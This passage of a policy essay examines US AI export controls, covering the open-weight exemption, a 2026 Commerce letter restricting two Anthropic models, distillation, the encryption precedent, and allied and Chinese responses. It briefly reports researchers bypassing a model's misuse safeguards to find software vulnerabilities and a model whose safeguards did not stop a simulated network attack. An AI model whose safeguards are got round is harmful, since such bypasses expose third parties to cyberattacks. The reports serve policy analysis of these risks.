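None of this applied to published weights. A developer could post its weights for anyone to download without a license, but to send the same file privately to one customer in Warsaw, it would have had to apply for a license it was unlikely to get. BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks". *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay that quotes this passage, calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. The exemption for published weights also fit the EAR, which generally exclude published technology and software, and it avoided the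 free-speech lawsuit that a ban on publishing would have invited. It also seemed to give up little in January 2025, because the largest well-known open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had been trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

The threshold was also meant to rise. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that a closed model weaker than the best open-weight model would have been exempt, even if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations. This was sensible, because there is little point in withholding a file when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that anyone who published a stronger open-weight model, including a Chinese developer, would have loosened the American control, because the closed American models it overtook would have become free to export.

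Chinese developers soon published strong models. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 a week after BIS announced the rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and scheduled the weights for release by July 27. British and American government testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Had the control on weights still been in force, it could have protected only the closed models' advantage over Kimi K3.

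BIS never enforced that control, and it ended with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The rules now address weights mainly through conditions attached to chips, such as limits on sharing models trained with licensed H200s. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, completed in August 2026, apparently leaves out open-weight models too, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

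### The letter of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although their weights were not being transferred. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released both on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

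On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities.

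The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. A laboratory with a few dozen engineers can comply by checking their passports, but Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

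An internet address would not have helped much, because it gives only a rough location. That might be enough to block users in Shanghai, but it does not distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. A payment card shows which bank issued it, not the holder's nationality. A passport check at sign-up would be better, though it would not show who used the account later. Many people also use a model through another company's software. If a hospital builds Fable into its records system, Anthropic may see one customer account for thousands of doctors and nurses, so the hospital would have to check their nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

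Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of named organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos was back for the approved American organizations, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

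By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nobody had found a way to sort users by nationality. The government got a change in how Anthropic protected its model, which is closer to regulating a company's internal practices than to controlling exports.

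The nationality rule failed as a filter. Americans lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, and even a working passport check might not have stopped a Chinese intelligence officer with a borrowed American account. The letter did cut off access within hours, which no order could do for a file already on thousands of computers. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, says it later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and several other weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If Anthropic is right, cutting off Fable removed very little capability from the world, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and the US government cannot switch them off.

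### Is access an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used it, according to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

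The second power fits the letter poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the license requirement was worldwide and covered even Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The law firm adds that the letter departed from BIS's long-standing advice on remote access, which was still on the bureau's website.

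A more basic problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users send it questions and get answers without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

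Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a better theory for the government. An individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, and the answer clearly reaches the user. But in his letter, Lutnick named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not say which controlled items the models could help someone develop.

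Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The court may never rule on these questions, because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The critics' reading of "release" seems better. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power avoids part of the problem by requiring a license for the chips, which are certainly exported.

### Learning from another model's answers

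A company can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This usually takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the strong model's answers provide good examples to train on.

DeepSeek measured the difference in its January 2025 paper on R1. The company trained a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and the result solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a competition mathematics exam. The same starting model reached 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. Also in January, a group led by Stanford researchers roughly doubled a similar model's score on that exam by training it on only 1,000 worked solutions from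 Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which comes to about $21 at $3 an hour per chip. Sixteen H100s are about 2 percent of the threshold for rented computing power.

Both experiments began with a capable model that somebody else had already trained at great expense. The student models learned mainly what their teacher models demonstrated, so a good exam score doesn't mean that they matched the teachers at everything. Distillation can help a developer catch up with competitors, but it is less clear that it can help a developer get ahead of them.

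Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor and does not establish how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models, but it suggests that it is hard to exclude a country from an online service. If a typical exchange produced 1,000 tokens at about four bytes each, the text would total about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

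The AI Diffusion Rule protected better against theft of a model's weights than against distillation, which trains another model on its answers. Approved data centers had to limit how fast information could leave any system connected to controlled weights, and take extra precautions if someone could extract the weights within six months. A one-terabyte file would take six months to extract at about 63 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 64 gigabytes of answers could leave in 12 days. A provider cannot slow the answers much further without ruining the service, so it has to look for suspicious accounts or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to an imitator.

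According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will probably argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The argument has some merit, because 16 million answers transfer part of what makes a model valuable. But it would apply to nearly any useful model, and a rule based on it would have to distinguish questions meant to copy a model from all others.

### Methods that need fewer chips

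Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year.

Even the low estimate, a threefold improvement each year, would weaken a fixed threshold. The largest cluster of H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a license has 757 chips, and at 40 percent of peak speed it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of progress at the low estimate, a model of the same ability would take a ninth of the operations, and the cluster could train it in about 14 months. At the high estimate, training would take about two months after a single year of progress.

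Many of these methods are public. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described a training technique called Muon in a blog post in December 2024. Two months later, Moonshot reported that an adapted version needed only about half the computing power of the usual technique. For a developer with a fixed number of chips, that is worth about as much as doubling the cluster. Moonshot then used Muon to train its Kimi K2 model. No license was involved, because Jordan had published the idea.

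Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. This also exposed a flaw in the rule's moving threshold, which depended on how many operations a developer would need to match the best published model. Better methods can lower that number even as the published models improve.

Published methods also help American developers, and developers with more chips can use them on a larger scale. Efficiency gains may therefore leave the gap between countries much the same while lowering the cost of any particular dangerous ability. That is good enough for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, away from everyone who might misuse it. For this reason, Barnett would restrict some AI research if governments decided to halt development. Export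 rules that exempt published work cannot restrict that research, and a ban on publishing would meet the objections that defeated an earlier attempt to control code.

### The encryption precedent

For most of the 1990s, the United States required a license to export software with strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key. Until 1996 it regulated most of this software as a munition. Companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, decrypted a message protected by a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. The limit on keys, like the threshold for chips, became outdated as computers improved.

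Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers abroad despite US export controls. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The controls didn't restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters later published the source code on more than 6,000 pages, legally shipped the books to Europe, and had volunteers scan the code back into a computer.

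Courts disagreed about whether the government could treat the book and the disk differently:

- In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington let the government restrict a disk of encryption code although it allowed exports of the book that contained the same code.
- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel in California held that source code could be protected speech, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system unlawfully restrained publication in advance. The full court then withdrew the opinion in order to rehear the case.
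- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court in Ohio also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a strong enough reason.

The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any of these cases reached the Supreme Court. It let companies export most consumer encryption after a review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying BIS. It was under pressure from the lawsuits and from American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors with stronger products. *Bernstein* is weaker support for a right to publish model weights than people often assume, because the opinion is no longer binding and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

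The argument from speech is also harder to make for weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn how a method works, as a cryptographer can with source code. Weights are closer to object code, and the *Bernstein* panel left open whether object code is speech. A developer could answer that researchers study published weights and write papers about what they find, and that people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. A court that followed *Junger* might accept that weights deserve some protection and still uphold a narrow ban on publishing a model that had proved dangerous.

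In practice, open-weight models are the closest parallel to encryption software. In both cases, one online posting is enough to spread the file, foreign developers offer alternatives, and restrictions may hurt American companies more than they hurt an adversary. The parallel is much weaker for closed-weight models. The mathematics of encryption was in textbooks, so a good programmer anywhere could write a strong program and run it on an ordinary computer. By contrast, training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, and its developer has commercial reasons to guard the file. Government help in preventing theft therefore serves the developer's interests, whereas encryption exporters wanted to sell their product worldwide.

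The encryption controls did have some effect. Widely used American products had weak encryption abroad for much of the decade, which presumably made eavesdropping easier. The controls also left behind an unintended security flaw. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

Considering AI software under current law, Cremean (2025) similarly concludes in *AI Export Controls* that many software controls would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. Before the government restricts an emerging technology, ECRA requires it to consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. For a model that anyone can already download, it is hard to see how a control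 could limit the spread at all.

### Taxing something that never reaches a port

Levies are also hard to apply to files. Customs officers can collect 25 percent of an H200's value because the chip arrives at a port with an importer and a declared price. A file that crosses a border over the internet has no importer or declared price. If the download is free, a 25 percent duty raises nothing. If a company copies a closed model to its own data center in Tokyo, there is no sale price to tax, and the model's value could be anything from the price of a disk to the cost of training it.

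The H200 levy is legally an import tariff. The administration could not use the same method to charge for exporting an American model such as Claude or GPT, because the model's weights start out in the United States.

Other countries could tax the file when it arrives, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed the moratorium. India and South Africa objected that it cost developing countries revenue as films, books and software moved online. The 2024 renewal was to end at the next ministerial conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first. Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that March and appear to have left without agreeing on another extension. If so, the moratorium has lapsed.

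The end of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions would permit such duties without making them easier to collect. Indonesia created tariff categories for software and other digital goods in 2018 but set the rate at zero. Many trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, separately forbid these duties among their members. A government that wanted to collect them would still have to identify the transmissions, and encrypted model weights look much like other encrypted traffic.

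Taxes on digital services avoid this because they don't depend on a border crossing. The European Union makes foreign companies register and pay value-added tax on what they sell to European consumers online, and the moratorium never covered such internal taxes. A government could tax subscriptions to an AI model the same way, but it would collect nothing from someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

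## How have other governments responded?

Taiwanese factories make AI chips with Dutch and Japanese machines, and a Chinese company may rent those chips in Malaysia. The United States can write its rules alone, but it needs other countries to enforce them and to refrain from selling the same things themselves. Some have adopted similar but usually weaker controls. China has retaliated and has also turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell.

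### Why China turns away chips it could buy

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on July 31, 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow sales again. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. By August Beijing was in effect blocking H20 sales. In September the regulator told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia designed to stay outside the US controls, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Customs officers then looked for both chips at major ports, The Express Tribune (2025) reports.

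China also resisted the H200. In the week in January 2026 when BIS made H200 sales possible, Chinese customs told its agents that the chip was not permitted, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A source quoted in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* called this "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s.

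In July Beijing relented a little. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should use Chinese chips first for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters. That would keep out more than two-thirds of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. Intermediaries have also smuggled in small numbers, evading China's own restrictions on chips that were legal to export.

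The officials gave no reasons in January, but several are plausible. A company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips and software is vulnerable if Washington changes its policy, as it did on the H20 in April 2025. Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. Dhar writes in *议员披露：Nvidia 获准向与中国军方及 Megaspeed 关联公司出售芯片* that Beijing was also wary of an arrangement that sent every chip through the United States for inspection.

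A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains the July quota better than security concerns do. Chinese chips can handle inference more easily than training, which would explain why the quota treats the two differently. If officials really believed that Washington could switch the chips off remotely, it would be odd to let the country's best developers train their models on them. The security worry may still be sincere, even if it was not the deciding factor.

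Beijing may not let Chinese companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip that needs no US license, in bulk, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. The article reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of the chips and that ByteDance has found that large groups of them can train small models.

### Rare earths as a counter-lever

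China has export controls too. Its strongest ones cover rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets that electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

| Introduced | What China controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
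| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials: a ban on exports to the United States | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium: a license for each export | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

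While China's 2024 ban on critical mineral exports is suspended, exporters of those minerals still need ordinary licenses, and sales to American military users remain illegal, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

China's October 2025 rule copied the American idea of applying export controls to goods made abroad. A magnet made in Germany could need a license from Beijing if controlled Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of its value. The American threshold for US content starts at 25 percent for most destinations. China's rule could also apply if the German factory used Chinese refining or magnet-making technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology.

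China's export controls have won concessions from Washington, including the July 2025 deal on chip-design software. Under a truce that November, China paused its October measures and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that Beijing extended its pause by only two months in November 2026 while the two governments negotiated. The short extension keeps pressure on Washington. When BIS announced the rule on rented computing power a week later, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

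### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls

China can make some AI chips itself, but it depends on foreign machines to do so. The Netherlands stopped sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, at the request of the first Trump administration. In 2023 it began requiring licenses for some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines.

The older machines are harder to control because the same machine can make both basic and advanced chips. A factory can print the 28-nanometer chips found in cars by exposing each layer once, or much finer 7-nanometer chips by exposing a layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Congress that the Dutch government let certain Chinese companies buy one such model, the NXT:1980i, for older types of chip. Ball (2025) writes in *Export Control Loopholes* that the buyers then stockpiled the machines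 or moved them to advanced production lines. Enforcing a license that limits what a machine may make requires later inspections, and Dutch inspectors can't enter Chinese factories at will.

Japan introduced licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes four rounds of tightening in less than three years. *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, also by Hamamoto, lists measuring tools, materials, design software and chips with high memory bandwidth among the items added in the May 2025 round. Japan formally requires licenses for every destination instead of singling out China, though exports to friendly countries are easier.

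American export restrictions depend on the factory as well as the machine. An American company needs a license to send even fairly ordinary equipment to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, whereas Japan mainly restricts a list of machines. A Japanese company can therefore sell an unlisted tool to a plant that an American competitor cannot supply. Ball says this happened with tools for etching and coating wafers, and that foreign companies' sales to China jumped after the US controls began.

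Taiwan restricts exports of the chips themselves. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted organizations, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them. Taiwan can now punish a repeat of Huawei's scheme at TSMC, but listed companies can still try to evade the controls by buying through unlisted ones, as they can with the US list.

### The MATCH Act

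In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. BIS meant the exemption to reward countries for running similar controls. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills attached to the defense bill, would put more pressure on these countries.

Once the bill became law, the US government would have 150 days to persuade its allies to adopt comparable restrictions, a period that could be extended by up to 90 days. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, if this effort failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions on the foreign manufacturers itself. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall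 in late May 2027.

The bill also covers repairs, software updates and technical help for machines at designated Chinese plants, and sets a policy of refusing licenses for these services. This restriction could matter more than the ban on new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but that without maintenance a factory's output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full service ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, which would be nearly €5 billion a year based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

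The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands wanted to make sure the bill did not pass. The Dutch government has twice restricted ASML under American pressure, so its objection is mostly about who decides on restrictions. It also has a fair complaint that the United States was inconsistent in asking a Dutch company to give up Chinese customers while licensing Nvidia to sell them H200s.

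Supporters of the MATCH Act can reply that this is a reason to tighten the rules on Nvidia, as the other two bills would. They can also point out that the older machines are still on sale after seven years of diplomacy. The Korea Times reports that the Trump administration has given technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it.

### Malaysia and Singapore

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies have to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. In the statement announcing the permit, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI gave one reason for it, telling companies to meet international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses".

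Chips could still enter Malaysia without a license, and data centers did not have to reveal who used them. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, half of that capacity could power 500,000 H100s, though much of it runs ordinary servers.

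In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a disclosure law that would record chip imports and electricity use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an objection that nobody can work out how many chips a building holds from its electricity use alone. An operator could sell 1,000 H100s and replace them with other servers without changing its electricity bill much. Inspectors would need serial numbers, and Johari did not say whether operators would have to provide them.

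Malaysia's disclosure requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). If BIS changes its threshold, Malaysia's will apparently change too. Johari has also told operators to follow the American rule on rented computing power, though the ministry was still asking Washington to clarify that rule. The ministry had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. Many operators of shared data centers don't have those details either, because they supply space and electricity to tenants who bring their own machines.

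Singapore has relied on prosecutions. It says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so prosecutors have charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would go. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they charged four companies over servers from Dell and Super Micro that may have contained Nvidia chips, and that the authorities seized assets worth S$56 million. By mid-November they had charged five people and six companies, some with money laundering, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026).

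Fraud charges let a small trading country like Singapore punish deception without taking a position on whether China should have the chips. But the approach works only if the supplier was deceived about where the chips were going. Cooperation with Washington has also been uneven. Despite the joint visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts in its own investigation that year.

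### The Gulf states and the European Union

The Gulf states have traded security promises for chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting conditions. At 54,000 TPP each, G42's chips would total 1.89 billion TPP, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the entire United Arab Emirates over three years. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software, says BIS justified easier treatment for the Emirates by citing military partnership and commitments to prevent diversion.

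This kind of bargain is easier to make in the Gulf than in Malaysia. In the Gulf, a few companies close to their governments buy most of the chips, and the United States can withhold the next shipment if one of them breaks its commitments. Malaysia has dozens of private operators, many of which built their businesses on Chinese demand. Compliance still needs to be checked in the Gulf, though, and outsiders can't judge how well the companies there keep their promises.

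The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation sets a common list of controlled goods, but national governments decide on licenses and can add their own controls, as the Netherlands did for ASML's chipmaking machines. An update in November 2025 added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the common list. The EU has no clear equivalent of the American limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, but a data center in Frankfurt that uses Nvidia chips still has to follow the American rule.

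### Can US law follow American technology abroad?

A country can normally make rules for its own territory and for its own citizens and companies elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule instead bases jurisdiction on the American technology or equipment that helped make a product. The United States holds that it keeps jurisdiction over the technology however many times it changes hands.

European governments rejected this argument in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures after about five months.

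The United States has a better argument when a product is dangerous in itself. International law lets a state act against some conduct abroad that threatens its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency, and selling a chip that could help design weapons might qualify. The version of the rule for Huawei is harder to justify because it covers many ordinary goods. Seagate, a hard-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives that most customers could buy without a license.

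Trade law has a similar exception for security. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the US chip controls in December 2022. In an earlier case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that governments may define their own security interests but must do so in good faith. China could argue that suspending a security rule in return for magnets shows that the rule was really being used for trade. Even if a panel agreed, the United States could block the ruling by appealing, because the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

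China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 US rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But China's own suspended rare-earth rule reaches just as far beyond its borders, so each government has given the other a precedent.

Companies mostly comply regardless of who has the better legal argument, because BIS can cut them off from American goods and software. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025. Defying Washington to keep its Chinese customers would put most of the other 80 percent at risk, because ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Malaysian data centers depend on Nvidia and on banks, and a Malaysian investment banker told The Straits Times that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".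 Bankers there said about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled.

A home government can do little to stop its companies from complying with US restrictions. EU law forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Iran, yet most large ones left Iran after the United States reimposed those sanctions in 2018. They preferred risking a European penalty to losing the American market.

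### When does business simply move?

Suppose Chinese factories spend $8 billion a year on a type of machine that four companies make equally well. If the United States bans sales by the one American maker, the other three can divide its $2 billion in sales, and the factories lose little beyond some time and bargaining power. If there is only one maker in the world, the same ban stops the supply completely.

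ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and it needs American parts to build them. The Dutch government agreed to ban their sale to China, and the ban has held since 2019. Etching and coating tools, by contrast, have several competing makers. Ball calls the result of restricting American sales of these tools "the worst of both worlds", because American companies lose the sales and China still gets the equipment. He is a former Trump adviser arguing for tighter controls, so he has a reason to stress the gaps, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect when one of several competitors leaves a market.

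The older ASML machines show that having a single supplier is not enough to secure export controls. The Netherlands can stop the sales, but it would bear the lost revenue and much of any Chinese retaliation, while the United States would get most of the security benefit. Washington could offer to share the cost, for example by helping ASML find other customers, or threaten penalties. The MATCH Act relies mainly on threats. These may work on ASML because it buys parts in America, but they also give European companies a reason to design American parts out of their next machines.

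Data centers can move more easily than a lithography industry. If Malaysia alone turned away Chinese customers, operators in India or Japan could build for them instead. The November 2026 rule limits this shift because its threshold for Chinese customers applies to data centers in every foreign country, and nearly all their operators want chips from the same few suppliers. The extra license requirement for Southeast Asia and Brazil is more likely to move business. A Thai company that needs a license for its chips competes with a Vietnamese one that may not need one, even if neither has any Chinese customers.

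## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, and at what cost?

Export controls could reduce how much computing power China has, make its models worse, or limit how widely it can run them. They can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a Chinese company can train a model that nearly matches the best American ones and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, similarly judged the controls by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure.

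### China's computing power by source

In spring 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use and where it came from:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
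| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About half of that figure comes from 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, they are worth nearly 1.8 million H100s, so legal imports add much more to China's capacity to run models than the table suggests.

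Epoch AI's later median for smuggling, 660,000, would raise the total to about 3 million.

Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. The estimate depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and on a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Chinese companies seem able to use this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

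A second ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million, working backward from the computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. The agreement is encouraging, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be partly luck.

ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents including rentals, and 9 percent without them. The lower figure is fairly close to that of Epoch AI, which used customs records to estimate where chips ended up. It found that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 had gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

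### Why Huawei's output looks both large and small

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that Huawei would probably produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, while American firms would produce 6.89 million. Four months later, Huawei was reported to have shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year. This doesn't show that Huawei beat the forecast, because the forecast is in B300 equivalents and the shipment figure counts individual chips.

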